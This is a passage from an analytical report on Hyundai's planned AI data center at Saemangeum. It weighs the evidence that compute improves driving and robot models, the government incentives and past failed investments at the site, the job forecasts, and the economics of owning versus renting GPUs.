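*Lao Siji* is also the best evidence that good driving AI doesn't require a huge computer. Its developers started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that could stay in its lane and follow a car but could not turn at an intersection. They retrained only 5 percent of its parameters on simulated drives and got a model that was competitive in Nvidia's 2026 end-to-end driving challenge. However, someone else had already trained openpilot's vision on a large amount of real driving. Hyundai could save money by using such models too, but it would own less of the result.

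The driving studies support premise three, but computing power helps only if there is varied data to train on. Ordinary traffic supplies too little variety, so Hyundai's best use for extra GPUs is probably closed-loop training on simulated hazards, provided it has enough real recordings to keep the simulator accurate.

### Robots are short of data

Robots have no equivalent of the millions of cars already on the road. Xiaomi's experiments are informative here because they varied data and model size separately, then tested real robots in unfamiliar rooms on tasks such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa.

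| First-stage training data (5-billion-parameter model) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

| Model size (about 20,000 hours of data) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2.6 billion parameters | 61% |
| 5.1 billion | 75% |
| 10.5 billion | 79% |

Doubling the model from 5.1 to 10.5 billion parameters added 4 percentage points, and doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added 6. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* identifies data volume as the main bottleneck, largely because first-stage prediction errors depended more on data than on model size.

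Other groups are also still seeing gains from more data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports no sign of a plateau at 20,000 hours of real robot data. *UniWAM* (2026) compares training on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with and without an equal amount of first-person human video. Error fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of hours, and success on real robots rose as error fell. The human video seemed to hurt when there was little data and help when there was a lot.

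*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, explains why useful robot data is scarcer than the number of hours suggests. Successive robot movements are so similar that much of a dataset is repetitive, and even language models soon stop benefiting from repeated data. Collecting more requires robots, operators and people to put everything back in place, none of which is included in the computing bill. *Teach and Grow* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which adding new objects and places often helped more than adding examples of the same situation.

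Hyundai could gain an advantage by training its AI on data from its own robots. The group wants to be able to build 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028, and to put Atlas, the humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, to work in its own plants. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would record 100,000 hours, as much as Xiaomi's first-stage collection, in about a week. But most of those hours would show the same few tasks in the same few factory halls. That data would probably make Atlas very good at working on Hyundai's own production lines, but help much less with training a robot to work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

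Two recent studies more directly support the case for computing power in robotics. *ScaleVLA* (2026) took image-and-text models of different sizes and added a network for generating movements to each. A real robot plugged in a charger more reliably with the largest model, which has 552 billion parameters, than with a 2-billion-parameter one. The large model helped most where robot data was scarce, apparently because what it had learned from text and pictures can make up for some of the missing robot experience. However, it also needs more hardware whenever the robot is working.

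The other study, Meta's *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026), trained "world models", which predict how a scene will change if a robot makes a certain movement. The robot receives a picture of the desired result, the computer tries out many sequences of movements in the model, and the robot carries out the one the model predicts will end closest to the picture. The models had between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, and the training data came from 23 public datasets with about 15,000 hours of video from 12 types of robot.

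The prediction error fell so regularly with computing power that researchers could forecast the quality of larger models from smaller ones. Some abilities appeared only above a certain scale. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often dropped it. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10^22 operations (single additions or multiplications) could solve tasks that involved moving objects. Since all the models learned from the same public data, a lack of computing power held the small ones back.

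### How large a computer this evidence supports

10^22 operations is a small job for Saemangeum. One of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can do roughly 2 × 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and perhaps half of that in practice. The first 20,000 GPUs would manage about 2 × 10^19 per second, so they could finish the job in about eight minutes. It would actually take longer, because a modest training run cannot keep so many chips busy. Li and colleagues report that their scaling experiments at Waymo also took somewhat more than 10^22 operations in total.

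In a month, the same GPUs could do about 5,000 times as much. The published studies show that driving and robot models improve with computing power, but only at a far smaller scale than Hyundai is paying for. They don't show whether the improvement continues up to 20,000 GPUs or whether that is too many.

There are good reasons a carmaker would need much more computing power than these studies used. End-to-end models have to process raw video from several cameras. Engineers run hundreds of experiments for each model they release, and closed-loop testing is ongoing. Labeling data and rebuilding clips as simulated scenes also take computing power. Hyundai has not published an estimate of how much of this work it expects to do, so outsiders cannot check whether 20,000 or 50,000 is the right number.

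The most demanding job would be training Hyundai's own general foundation model. A common rule of thumb, also given in *Physical AI*, puts training at about six operations per parameter for each token, a small unit of text or image data. Training a model as large as the one in *ScaleVLA* on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^25 operations. That would occupy all 20,000 GPUs for almost three weeks, assuming no failures or competing jobs.

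But Xiaomi and *ScaleVLA* both started with an existing general model and added the part that moves the robot. If Hyundai does the same, a much smaller computer may be enough for each model. If Jin's "starting from the foundation model" means that Hyundai wants to train the general model as well, the group can easily fill the data center, but it will be competing with the largest AI companies at what they do best. The size of the center therefore depends heavily on how much of the AI Hyundai chooses to make itself.

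### Where Hyundai and its rivals stand

Hyundai spreads its own AI work across several companies. Its Advanced Vehicle Platform division, led by Park Min-woo, and the software subsidiary 42dot are developing a "large driving model" and end-to-end driving for the group's cars. Motional, a U.S. robotaxi company that Hyundai controls, is working on fully driverless cars. Boston Dynamics makes Atlas and the four-legged robot Spot, and Hyundai's Robotics Lab develops other robots.

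Hyundai has more experience with robots than most carmakers because in 2021 it bought control of Boston Dynamics, which had already been building walking machines for decades. Its position in driving is weaker. The deal with Waymo suggests that Hyundai does not expect 42dot or Motional to make outside driving AI unnecessary soon. Dividing the work among several companies also makes it harder to combine their data to improve the AI. Motional robotaxis and family Kias record with different sensors, and Hyundai will get less out of a shared computer if each company trains its own model on its own data.

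Tesla is the obvious comparison because it sells cars, develops a humanoid robot and trains the AI for both. It told shareholders in July 2025 that Cortex, its training computer in Texas, had reached the equivalent of 67,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. A GPU from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does a little over twice as many training operations per second as an H100. If Hyundai's first 20,000 GPUs are Blackwells, they would equal about 45,000 H100s, and the full 50,000 would equal about 115,000.

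On those figures, the financed part of Hyundai's plan is about two thirds of what Tesla had in mid-2025, and Tesla's computer has probably grown since. The full plan would be well above Tesla's mid-2025 figure. 송's July article reports that Hyundai has signed a supply contract for the 50,000 Blackwell GPUs that were only a goal in 2025.

Chinese carmakers have shown that a smaller computer can be enough to get started. XPeng, which also develops self-driving cars and humanoid robots, said in 2025 that it was training its models on a cluster of about 10,000 GPUs. HMG AI Factory would start with 20,000, twice as many, and its chips would probably be more powerful.

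Hyundai's plan is therefore a normal size for a carmaker that wants to train its own driving AI, but its timing is less favorable. Tesla and XPeng were already training on their computers in 2025, and their cars have been collecting data for the next version since then. If Hyundai waited until Saemangeum opened in early 2030, it would start about five years behind them. The GPUs that HMG AI Factory can use elsewhere before then may therefore matter more to Hyundai's driving AI than the data center does.

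## The government's case for Saemangeum and the doubts about its promises

The location matters more to the government than to Hyundai, which can begin training its models wherever HMG AI Factory finds space for GPUs. The government wants new industry outside the Seoul area. It has also been working on Saemangeum for 35 years and has had trouble filling the land.

### Why the state wants Hyundai there

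About half of all South Koreans live in and around Seoul, on roughly an eighth of the country's land. Companies settle there to hire engineers, who stay because the companies are there. A carmaker that moved to North Jeolla alone would lose the benefits of being near Seoul without gaining useful companies nearby. This is the best argument for the state to help one large company move first.

In Gwangju in June 2026, President Lee Jae-myung called balanced development an unavoidable priority, according to 안's *삼성·SK, 서남권 896조원 투자…정부·기업 MOU 체결* (2026). Samsung, SK and other chip companies had just announced there that they would invest 896 trillion won in the country's southwest. In February, Lee had promised full support for Hyundai's plan and said he wanted it to become a model for companies expanding into the regions, as Asia Economy's *Stock Surges and Record-Breaking Investment Unveiled*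 (2026) reports. Hyundai's 8.9 trillion won is about 1 percent of what the chip companies announced. Their factories could bring engineers and suppliers that Hyundai also needs to the southwest, or draw them away from Gunsan.

Saemangeum's main attraction is land. The site is two thirds the size of Seoul and mostly empty, and a single national agency plans it, so the state can quickly change the rules for a plot. Hyundai signed its memorandum in February, and by early July the agency had approved a new plan for the industrial complex. The Seoul Shinmun (2026) reports in *새만금 국가산단 개발·실시계획 변경* that the agency changed land for support facilities to mixed use to help Hyundai's investment. The agency also set the location of a station to bring in power from floating solar panels.

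The province expects successful trials of vehicles and robots to bring a second round of investment by Hyundai and attract more technology companies, according to 김. Kim Min-seok, who heads the governing party's committee on growth, said after visiting the site in October that Saemangeum could become the world's number one in physical AI.

The idea is plausible for robots. They would be trained in the data center, built in the factory, and tested in the hydrogen city, and parts makers would move nearby. The data center alone would attract few companies, because its GPUs come from abroad and its users can connect from Seoul. The robot factory gives suppliers a better reason to move, but it accounts for less than 5 percent of the Valley's budget, and Hyundai does not plan to start building it until 2028.

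### 16 trillion won and 71,000 jobs

In February, Hyundai Motor Group announced that it expects the Valley to have an economic effect of 16 trillion won and create about 71,000 jobs. Asia Economy reports that the estimate uses input-output tables from the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank. The bank publishes these tables for anyone to use, so their use does not mean that the bank checked the forecast.

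An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry for each won of its own output. If *f* is the new spending, listed by industry, and *A* is the table, the total output needed to meet that spending is:

x = f + Af + A²f + … = (I − A)⁻¹f

The first term is the spending itself, such as a contract for a building. The second is what the builder buys, such as steel. The third is what the steelmaker buys, and so on in ever smaller amounts. To get the number of jobs, economists then multiply each industry's extra output by the number of people it employs per won of output.

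Dividing Hyundai's forecasts by its budget gives 1.8 won of output per won spent and about 8 jobs per billion won. Both ratios are typical of this method, so the 16 trillion won Hyundai forecasts is probably total output, which includes the 8.9 trillion won of original spending. Total output also counts materials such as steel beams twice, once in the steelmaker's sales and again in the price of the building, so Korea's income would rise by much less than 16 trillion won.

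In the job figure, a "job" is one person's work for one year, because the tables compare a year's employment with a year's output. If Hyundai spends the money over ten years, as the province says, 71,000 jobs means about 7,100 people working at any one time. They could be anywhere in the country, since Hyundai Motor Group describes the jobs as "direct, indirect and induced employment in Korea" and gives no separate figure for Gunsan or the province. "Induced" jobs are normally those created when the newly employed spend their wages, for example in restaurants.

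Imports are a larger problem. Buying GPUs from Nvidia creates few jobs in South Korea, except at the Korean companies that make memory for them. If Hyundai counted its whole budget as domestic spending in the tables, the 2.2 trillion won GPU package would account for about 17,600 of the 71,000 jobs. Hyundai may have deducted imports first, but it has not published the calculation.

The method also assumes that the workers would otherwise be idle and the money unspent. When an electrician leaves a building site in Jeonju for one in Gunsan, total employment does not rise, and the state could have lent its 1.2 trillion won to another company.

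Hyundai has not said how many of the jobs are permanent, but Meta's data centers in the United States allow a rough estimate. Meta has put the permanent staff of its 460,000-square-meter data center in Altoona, Iowa, at about 400. In 2024, it planned for about 500 permanent workers and a peak of 5,000 construction workers at a 370,000-square-meter data center in Louisiana. At the same ratios, Hyundai's 101,950-square-meter building would have 90 to 140 permanent workers and a peak of about 1,400 construction workers. The permanent staff could be somewhat larger, because AI data centers hold more equipment per square meter than older ones.

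| Work | Where | How long it lasts | Rough number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructing the data center | Gunsan | about three years | 1,400 at the peak |
| Running the data center | Gunsan | decades | 100 to 300 |
| Making robots and their parts | Gunsan | as long as the robots sell | not published |
| Supplying materials, equipment and services | all of South Korea | until the orders end | probably a large part of the 71,000 |

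Even 300 permanent jobs would be less than half a percent of the number forecast. Gunsan's hopes for lasting jobs depend on the robot factory and the companies that might follow it.

### What the state offers in return

A national committee approved a revised master plan for Saemangeum on 28 October 2026, two days before Hyundai opened its office. The plan moves the completion date for the whole development from 2050 to 2035, 김 reports. It sets aside 37.5 square kilometers of industrial land across Gunsan, Gimje and Buan. Hyundai's Valley would need about 3 percent of this land. A rush of battery companies to Saemangeum had already increased demand for land, but the province credits Hyundai with prompting the revision, because the old plan was too slow for its projects.

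The more important change is who pays for the land. Until now, private investors were supposed to fill in the sea at their own expense and recover the money later, and many hesitated because they could not tell when that would be. Under the new plan, the public Saemangeum Development Corporation will issue bonds to fund the work and do it itself. This should make reclamation faster, but it shifts the risk to the corporation, which will be left with empty land and debt if too few companies come. The province lists the size and timing of the bonds among the conditions for finishing by 2035.

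The data center does not have to wait for any of this, because its plot is in the industrial complex and construction is due to start in March. The later parts of the Valley and the companies the province hopes will follow Hyundai have more to gain from the plan.

The province also wants the government to designate two kinds of special zone at Saemangeum, with looser rules, financial help, and lower corporate tax and customs duties. On 29 October, the province was still asking members of parliament to support the law that one of the zones depends on. The benefit to the data center would probably be modest at first, because a company saves corporate tax only when it makes a profit, and HMG AI Factory will have to write off expensive GPUs in its first years. South Korea already charges no duty on most computers and chips under an international trade agreement.

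김 reports that at the same meeting the province asked for more national funding for rental plots in the industrial complex and for a "robot valley". Cheap rent would help smaller suppliers, which may not be able to buy land. Renting also makes it easier for companies to leave, since they have less money tied up in the site.

The state would also pay much of the cost of the hydrogen city. According to Asia Economy, it would be located in a planned waterfront city of 6.6 square kilometers, where the government is already building the infrastructure. The province wants to change the law so that national funds can support Hyundai's part too.

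| Offer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New zoning for Hyundai's land | approved in July |
| Revised master plan | approved in October |
| Special zones with tax relief | not yet designated |
| More national money for rented land | requested by the province |
| New port with two berths | due in 2027 |
| International airport | due in 2030, but two courts have annulled its basic plan |
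| Railway | due in 2033 |

The state has moved quickly on decisions that require little spending, such as zoning. Most of the large spending is still to come, and the railway is due four years after the data center's planned completion. A data center can operate without a railway once its equipment has arrived by road, while a factory that ships 30,000 robots a year has more use for the port than a data center does.

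The state has finished large projects at Saemangeum before. According to Asia Economy's *Saemangeum East-West Road Opens... SK Signs Investment Agreement Worth 2.1 Trillion Won*, construction of a 16.5-kilometer road across the site began in November 2015, and the road opened five years later.

### The airport case

The government chose the Saemangeum airport as a balanced-development project in January 2019. It exempted the airport from the preliminary feasibility study, which normally tests whether a large public project is worth its cost. The transport ministry published the basic plan in June 2022, and 1,308 people sued to have it annulled. The trial court ruled in their favor in September 2025.

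The Seoul High Court ruled for them again on 18 November 2026, for reasons set out in *새만금 공항 건설, 항소심도 취소 결론* (최, 2026). The court reasoned that an airport's economic benefits depend on its operating safely, and that a single collision with birds can kill many people. The ministry's own model showed a considerably higher risk at Saemangeum than at other Korean airports, but the ministry called a collision unlikely, relying mainly on experience at the neighboring Gunsan Airport. The judges also expected the airport to reduce the number of birds on the Seocheon tidal flat to the north and damage their habitat. They concluded that the plan was unlawful because the ministry had not weighed the public interests properly.

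The court accepted that the region had an economic need for an airport, 정 (2026) reports in *새만금공항 기본계획 2심도 취소…국토부, 대법원 상고할까*, but it objected to how the ministry had chosen the site. The ministry has since appealed to the Supreme Court, according to 정 (2026) in *새만금공항 건설 대법원 판단 받는다…국토부, 2심 취소 판결에 상고*, so the annulment is not final.

A High Court victory would still not allow the airport to open by 2030. In a 2024 briefing for residents, the Seoul Regional Office of Aviation allowed 54 months for construction. To finish by the end of 2030, the contractor had to start by July 2026, when the case was still before the High Court. A start in January 2027 would mean opening in mid-2031 at the earliest. The revised master plan kept the 2030 date even though a court had annulled the airport's basic plan a year earlier.

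At a forum in parliament on 30 November, the province argued that investments like Hyundai's had made an international airport more necessary, and speakers warned that a long delay could hurt efforts to attract companies, 김 reports. Environmental groups also doubt that a new civilian airport could operate independently so close to Gunsan Airport, because the two would share airspace, according to 김's *“전북 성장축” vs “재검토”…항소심 선고 앞둔 새만금국제공항* (2026).

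A data center needs few flights, and its engineers can get there by road, although Hyundai listed air connections among its reasons for choosing Saemangeum. The case is more useful as a warning about the government's promised dates, especially for companies that would choose Saemangeum because of them.

### The objections to reclamation

In their complaint against the airport, Kim Yeon-tae and 1,307 others argue that the whole Saemangeum project was political from the start. It began as an election promise by Roh Tae-woo in December 1987, and they say the state never properly assessed the environmental damage or the economic case. The seawall cut the tidal flats off from the sea in April 2006 and killed much of what lived there. The airport would bury the Sura flat, which according to the complaint is the only one left inside the wall, kept alive by the seawater that still gets in.

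The project's history gives some support to the plaintiffs' economic complaint. In March 2006, the Supreme Court ruled that reclamation, then planned mainly for farming, was in the public interest. The 2007 plan still reserved 72 percent of the land for farming, but the government cut that to 30 percent a year later, as Asia Economy's *Construction Halted and Plans Changed Multiple Times Since 1991 Groundbreaking* reports.

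Fishers and shellfish gatherers had the most direct grievance because the seawall took away their fishing grounds, and some joined the protests against it. Neither they nor the environmental groups appear to have campaigned against Hyundai's data center. It would be an odd target, since the surrounding tidal flats were damaged long ago and the building needs no new seawall.

Hyundai's investment has an indirect effect because it helped persuade the state to finish reclamation 15 years earlier, which leaves less time to change course on the areas still under water. But the new plan also provides for more sluice gates and a tidal power plant, which could benefit the remaining wetlands if they let more seawater through the wall. The airport judgment is a reason to take such questions seriously before construction, because a court may annul a project years after the state has committed to it.

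### Samsung, SK and the empty plots

Saemangeum has been promised an investment of this size before. In April 2011, Samsung signed a memorandum of understanding to spend 7.6 trillion won on green energy facilities there, according to *Samsung to invest $7.04 bn in wetland green town* (2011). Construction was to start in 2021 but never did. In July 2016, the Seoul Shinmun reported that Samsung was about to withdraw officially, according to *Samsung to withdraw W7.6tr Saemangeum investment plan* (2016).

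SamMobile reports that by then Samsung had given up the wind and solar power businesses that would have used the site. In *A Case Study on the Failure of the Building in Collaborative Governance*, 김 also names changed circumstances as the first factor in the failure. Samsung could leave with little loss because it had no obligations under the memorandum for a decade.

SK's plan resembles Hyundai's more closely. In November 2020 a group of SK companies signed an agreement worth 2.1 trillion won for a data center and a cluster of start-ups. Aju Daily reports that the main spending would be 1 trillion won on submarine cables and 1 trillion on the data center, all by 2029. In return, SK would get the right to build 200 megawatts of floating solar power. Asia Economy reports that the agency offered this reward to companies that invested more than 600 billion won. Hwang's *SK E&S Launches Saemangeum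 Floating Solar Power Development Project in Full Swing* describes a second agreement, in April 2021, in which SK and the agency confirmed the plan.

SK appears not to have opened a data center at Saemangeum since. The reason is less clear than in Samsung's case, but the state was slow to do its part. In July 2026 it was still deciding where to put the station for floating solar power, almost six years after promising SK the right to produce that power. The 2029 deadline has not passed, so SK's plan could still go ahead, even if late.

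| | Samsung | SK | Hyundai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | April 2011 | November 2020 | February 2026 |
| Sum | 7.6 trillion won | 2.1 trillion won | 8.9 trillion won |
| Planned timing | construction from 2021 | investment by 2029 | construction from March 2027 |
| Result so far | withdrawn | no data center known to be open | two-storey design approved |

Smaller companies have also left plots empty. *새만금 드라이브 걸지만… 입주계약 기업 18곳 '첫삽'도 못떴다* (신, 2026) reports that 79 companies had contracts for the industrial complex in September, with planned investments of 14.6 trillion won. Eighteen had not started construction, although many of those had signed their contracts long before. An opposition politician's office compiled the figures, but it used the agency's own records.

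Those 18 companies had promised nearly 8 trillion won, more than half of the total. Their plans were on average about four times as large as those of the other 61. Big projects take longer to prepare, so some of the 18 may still build, but the figures suggest that a project's size does little to prevent delay at Saemangeum. They also show that a contract for a plot is little guarantee that a company will build on it, and Hyundai still has to sign one for the data center.

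Even supporters of the project acknowledge this history. Kim Min-seok said in October that people had called the plans for Saemangeum "hope torture", a Korean expression for keeping someone waiting with promises. He thought Hyundai's investment and the new master plan had made the future clearer.

### What Hyundai would lose by leaving

Hyundai's supporters can reply that it has already done more than Samsung ever did. Eight months after signing, it had a decision by five affiliates, an approved building review and staff in Gunsan. This is a fair point, and Hyundai's early construction date also strengthens their case, because the public will know within months whether the company met it. But if Hyundai gave up the project, it would lose much more money on some of these steps than on others.

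| Step | Money committed so far | What Hyundai would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Gunsan office | rent and salaries | very little, since the staff can move |
| Building review | the cost of the design | most of that cost |
| AutoEver's board decision | its part of the initial 2.9 billion won | some credibility with investors |
| GPU package | little until HMG AI Factory buys the chips | depends on the resale price, but other sites can use them |
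| Building, cooling and grid connection | little before construction | most of the money, since nobody can move a foundation |

The office is the cheapest of these to abandon. It is useful evidence that Hyundai wants to solve the practical problems of building at Saemangeum, because a company that had lost interest would not pay people to pursue permits. But it doesn't show what Hyundai will do if those problems prove expensive.

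The board decision is stronger evidence. AutoEver is a listed company and has disclosed its plan, so it would have to announce any retreat publicly. The Korea Exchange can also penalize companies that reverse what they have disclosed. Still, AutoEver can change the timing and size of its stake, and the money is for the GPU company, which can operate elsewhere.

Backing out would also hurt Hyundai politically. The president attended the signing, the state has rewritten its plan for the area, and a public fund is to own nearly half of HMG AI Factory. Hyundai needs the government's goodwill on many other matters, including rules for self-driving cars. The risk of losing it should discourage an open withdrawal, but would do less to prevent a smaller data center or repeated delays.

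The spending that would make it hard for Hyundai to leave Saemangeum starts with construction and the large equipment orders for it. Until then, the main risk is that Hyundai will stop needing the site. Samsung lost interest in Saemangeum when it left the business that needed the site, and Hyundai could lose interest too if it found a cheaper way to get its computing power.

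## Whether Hyundai should own the computing power or rent it

Renting would be the obvious cheaper option. Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour, or thousands at a time on contracts of a year or more. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, has signed a $3.5 billion computing deal with the British AI cloud company Nscale, according to Compute Forecast's *Hyundai Moves Into AI Infrastructure With $6.74 Billion Saemangeum Valley Data Center*. That is almost as much as Hyundai wants to spend on its data center.

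Hyundai Motor and Kia will formally be renters too, because they are to lease their GPUs from HMG AI Factory. But Hyundai's affiliates control that company, which has to repay its loans from the leasing fees. The group as a whole therefore bears most of the risk of ownership.

### The case for owning

A rental company charges for its chips, building, electricity and staff, plus a profit. A customer that keeps the same GPUs busy for years can avoid paying that profit by buying them. Hyundai wants to train and test driving models around the clock. Several affiliates would share the machines, so one could use capacity that another leaves idle.

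Hyundai also has a good reason to keep control of its driving data. Its cars record streets, faces and license plates, and some cloud companies are competitors. Google's parent, for example, also owns Waymo. The recordings are also hard to move, so the GPUs should be close to them. Sending 100 petabytes (100 million gigabytes) over a fast 100-gigabit-per-second line takes about three months. However, Hyundai could get most of these benefits by renting a closed-off part of a Korean data center for several years. It already relies on contracts and logs to protect its data in H Chat Pro.

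Assured supply is a better argument for buying at the moment, because rents are rising and an owner doesn't pay the increases. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites figures from the price tracker Silicon Data for the B200, an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. Its spot rent, the current market price, rose 28 percent between May and November 2026. Rents rose 22 percent on 12-month contracts and 14 percent on 24-month contracts. Jin Eun-sook said in August that Hyundai was getting as many GPUs as it needed through its partnership with Nvidia, 설 reports.

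An owner can also sell the hours it does not need. If HMG AI Factory rented out 20,000 GPUs for a fifth of the time at $5 per GPU-hour, it would take in about $175 million a year. But Hyundai had not disclosed the planned split between group and outside customers when 남 reported on the company in October. A week later, 남 described a service for companies and institutions in general. The financing approved in late November, however, is for GPUs that group companies will lease.

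Income from renting out spare capacity is also least reliable when Hyundai would need it most. If demand for AI computing falls, many owners will have idle GPUs at the same time and rents will drop. Outside customers want reliable capacity, which Hyundai can't promise if it needs the GPUs back for its next driving model.

### The case for renting

If Hyundai rents, it doesn't have to raise 5.8 trillion won or wait for a building. It can start with 2,000 GPUs, find out how much they improve its driving model and then decide whether to rent 20,000. When Nvidia releases a faster chip, Hyundai can switch to it once the rental contract ends. It can also stop renting, which matters because the group will need far fewer GPUs if it ends up adapting other companies' models.

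Renting thousands of GPUs is less flexible than renting a few by the hour, though. To train one large model, a customer needs chips connected by a fast network and available for weeks without interruption. Cloud companies usually want a long commitment for that, so the customer also pays for idle hours. Figure's deal shows that even a company that doesn't build a data center can take on an obligation of billions of dollars.

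### What an hour would cost

Dividing the budget of 5.8 trillion won by 50,000 GPUs gives 116 million won for each GPU and its share of the building. That was about $80,000 at February's exchange rate. The won has risen since, and at the rate in The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026) it is about $88,000. The example uses the February figure, which is more favorable to owning.

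Running the GPU costs money too. These are rough assumptions for one GPU over one year:

- **Electricity: $2,300.** The GPU and its share of the cooling and networking draw 2 kilowatts, at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- **Staff, repairs and insurance: $2,700.** A staff of 200 accounts for only about $400 of this.
- **Interest: $2,000.** This is 5 percent on half the purchase price, because the debt shrinks as Hyundai repays it.

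The cost of one hour of useful work is then:

cost per hour = (P/T + R) / (8,760 × u)

*P* is the purchase price of $80,000, *T* the number of years in service, *R* the yearly running cost of $7,000, and *u* the share of time the GPU is busy. A year has 8,760 hours.

| Years in service | Busy 90% of the time | Busy 60% | Busy 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $3.42 | $5.14 | $10.27 |
| 5 | $2.92 | $4.38 | $8.75 |
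| 6 | $2.58 | $3.87 | $7.74 |

Rental prices vary just as widely. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $9.52 an hour for the B200 on 28 November, and $10.85 for the newer B300. But GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which compares more than 35 providers, listed the B200 for as little as $3.06 an hour in September.

Hyundai would probably pay a price between $3.06 and $9.52. The $3.06 listing, the cheapest, is two months older and probably for a few GPUs, perhaps ones that the provider can take back at short notice. A customer that signs for thousands of GPUs over several years should get a better price than $9.52. Whether owning is cheaper than renting depends on where the price falls in that range. At $9.52, owning is cheaper in every case in the table except four years at 30 percent use. At $3.06, it is cheaper only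 if the GPUs are busy 90 percent of the time and last at least five years.

Today's price is also a poor guide to the next five years, because the rent for a given chip normally falls as it ages. The H100, which came out in 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If the B200's rent fell from $9.52 to that level in four years, it would drop about 27 percent a year and average about $5.60 over five years.

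| B200 rent over five years | Owning is cheaper if the GPUs are busy more than |
|---|---|
| stays at $3.06 | 86% of the time |
| falls from $9.52 to $2.74 | 47% |
| stays at $9.52 | 28% |

The future rental price and how busy Hyundai can keep the GPUs therefore matter most, because each can change the result by a factor of three. Using the GPUs for six years instead of four lowers the cost by only a quarter. Electricity is a tenth of the yearly cost over five years, so even a doubling of its price would not decide whether Hyundai should own or rent. Hyundai can't control the rental price, but it knows its own demand better than anyone else and has published nothing about it.

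The middle row is the most realistic. On that assumption, the first 20,000 GPUs would pay off if about 9,400 of them were busy at any given time, which is close to the size of the cluster XPeng was using in 2025. For all 50,000 to pay off, about 23,500 would have to be busy. Hyundai has a reasonable case for owning the first batch, and a much weaker one for committing to the other 30,000 before it knows how busy the first ones are.

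The purchase price of $80,000 may well be too low. The package the National Growth Fund approved in November comes to 110 million won per GPU, about $83,000 at the December rate, and doesn't pay for the building. Building a data center typically costs $10 million or more per megawatt, excluding chips, which adds at least $20,000 for a GPU that draws 2 kilowatts. At a total of $105,000 per GPU, Hyundai would have to keep its GPUs busy 58 percent of the time instead of 47 percent.

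A half-empty center would be worse. If Hyundai spent the whole 5.8 trillion won but installed only 20,000 GPUs, each would cost about $200,000. With a five-year life and 60 percent use, an hour of GPU time would cost about $9.50, as much as renting at November's high price. This is a worst case, because the building would keep its value for longer than five years and Hyundai could add chips later. Still, it shows that the number of GPUs in the building affects the cost more than cheap electricity or a small staff does.

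### How the purchase date affects the value

GPUs usually become uncompetitive before they wear out. A new chip does more work with the same electricity and space, so the rent customers will pay for an old one falls until it no longer covers power and repairs. In the example, those cost about 57 cents an hour, well below the H100's rent of $2.74 an hour, so a GPU can still be worth running after four years even though it has lost most of its value.

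The figure of 27 percent a year is only a rough estimate, because it compares two different chips in the same autumn rather than following one chip over time. The current shortage of Blackwell GPUs probably exaggerates the difference, since 钛媒体 reports that B200 rents have risen much more than those of the H100 and other older chips. If the shortage ends, the B200 could at first lose value faster than 27 percent a year.

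The purchase date matters a great deal because the center does not open until early 2030. GPUs bought in early 2027 would be three years old by then, with two years left of a five-year life. If their rental value fell 27 percent a year, they would have lost about 60 percent of it. A new generation of AI chips now comes out about once a year (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Approves $1.65 Billion for Hyundai to Buy 20,000 GPUs*). Hyundai's engineers would also have to move the old machines into a building whose power and cooling they could otherwise design for the newest ones.

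The GPUs that HMG AI Factory buys with the November package will probably do most of their useful work before Saemangeum opens. Hyundai will then need to make a second large purchase around 2029 to fill the new building with up-to-date chips, and this purchase is not yet financed.

The supply contract for 50,000 Blackwell GPUs that 송 reported in July could be a problem. Blackwell was Nvidia's newest generation when Hyundai set its target in October 2025, but Nvidia planned to ship its successor, Rubin, in 2026. If the contract obliges Hyundai to take all 50,000 Blackwells within a year or two, the group will open its data center with old chips. If Hyundai can exchange some of them for newer models, the contract is valuable because it gives the group a place in the queue. Hyundai has not published the terms, and Faisal writes that it has not said which GPUs the November package will buy.

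Waiting also has drawbacks, because Hyundai's rivals are training models now and GPU prices could keep rising. But there is some reason to be patient. In Silicon Data's figures, rents for 24-month contracts rose only half as much as spot rents, which suggests that customers and cloud companies expect at least part of the shortage to pass.

### GPUs before 2030

HMG AI Factory plans to use other sites until the data center is finished, so renting loses much of its speed advantage. Hyundai could order GPUs, put them in an existing data center and begin training in 2027, if Nvidia delivers by then. But Hyundai has not announced an order date or a location.

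Finding a location may be difficult. At 2 kilowatts each, 20,000 GPUs need about 40 megawatts, far more than a company can add to an ordinary server room. HMG AI Factory may have to spread them over several buildings. That would work well for simulation and many small experiments, because each GPU or small group can work alone. Training one very large model across several sites is harder, because the GPUs must constantly exchange results.

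Hyundai would also have to pay the owners of those buildings for space and cooling. Under this plan, it would own the GPUs, which lose value faster than the buildings it rents. This still makes sense if GPUs are scarcer than space. If the interim sites work well and demand turns out to be modest, the group could also extend those leases and build less at Saemangeum.

Hyundai has not published how many GPUs its companies use today, so outsiders can't tell whether 20,000 GPUs would double its computing power or multiply it by twenty. A company that was already using 10,000 GPUs around the clock could easily justify buying 20,000. Some of Hyundai's computing already runs on rented machines. Hyundai Motor and Amazon announced in 2023 that the carmaker had chosen Amazon's cloud division as its preferred provider. AutoEver also runs servers for the group.

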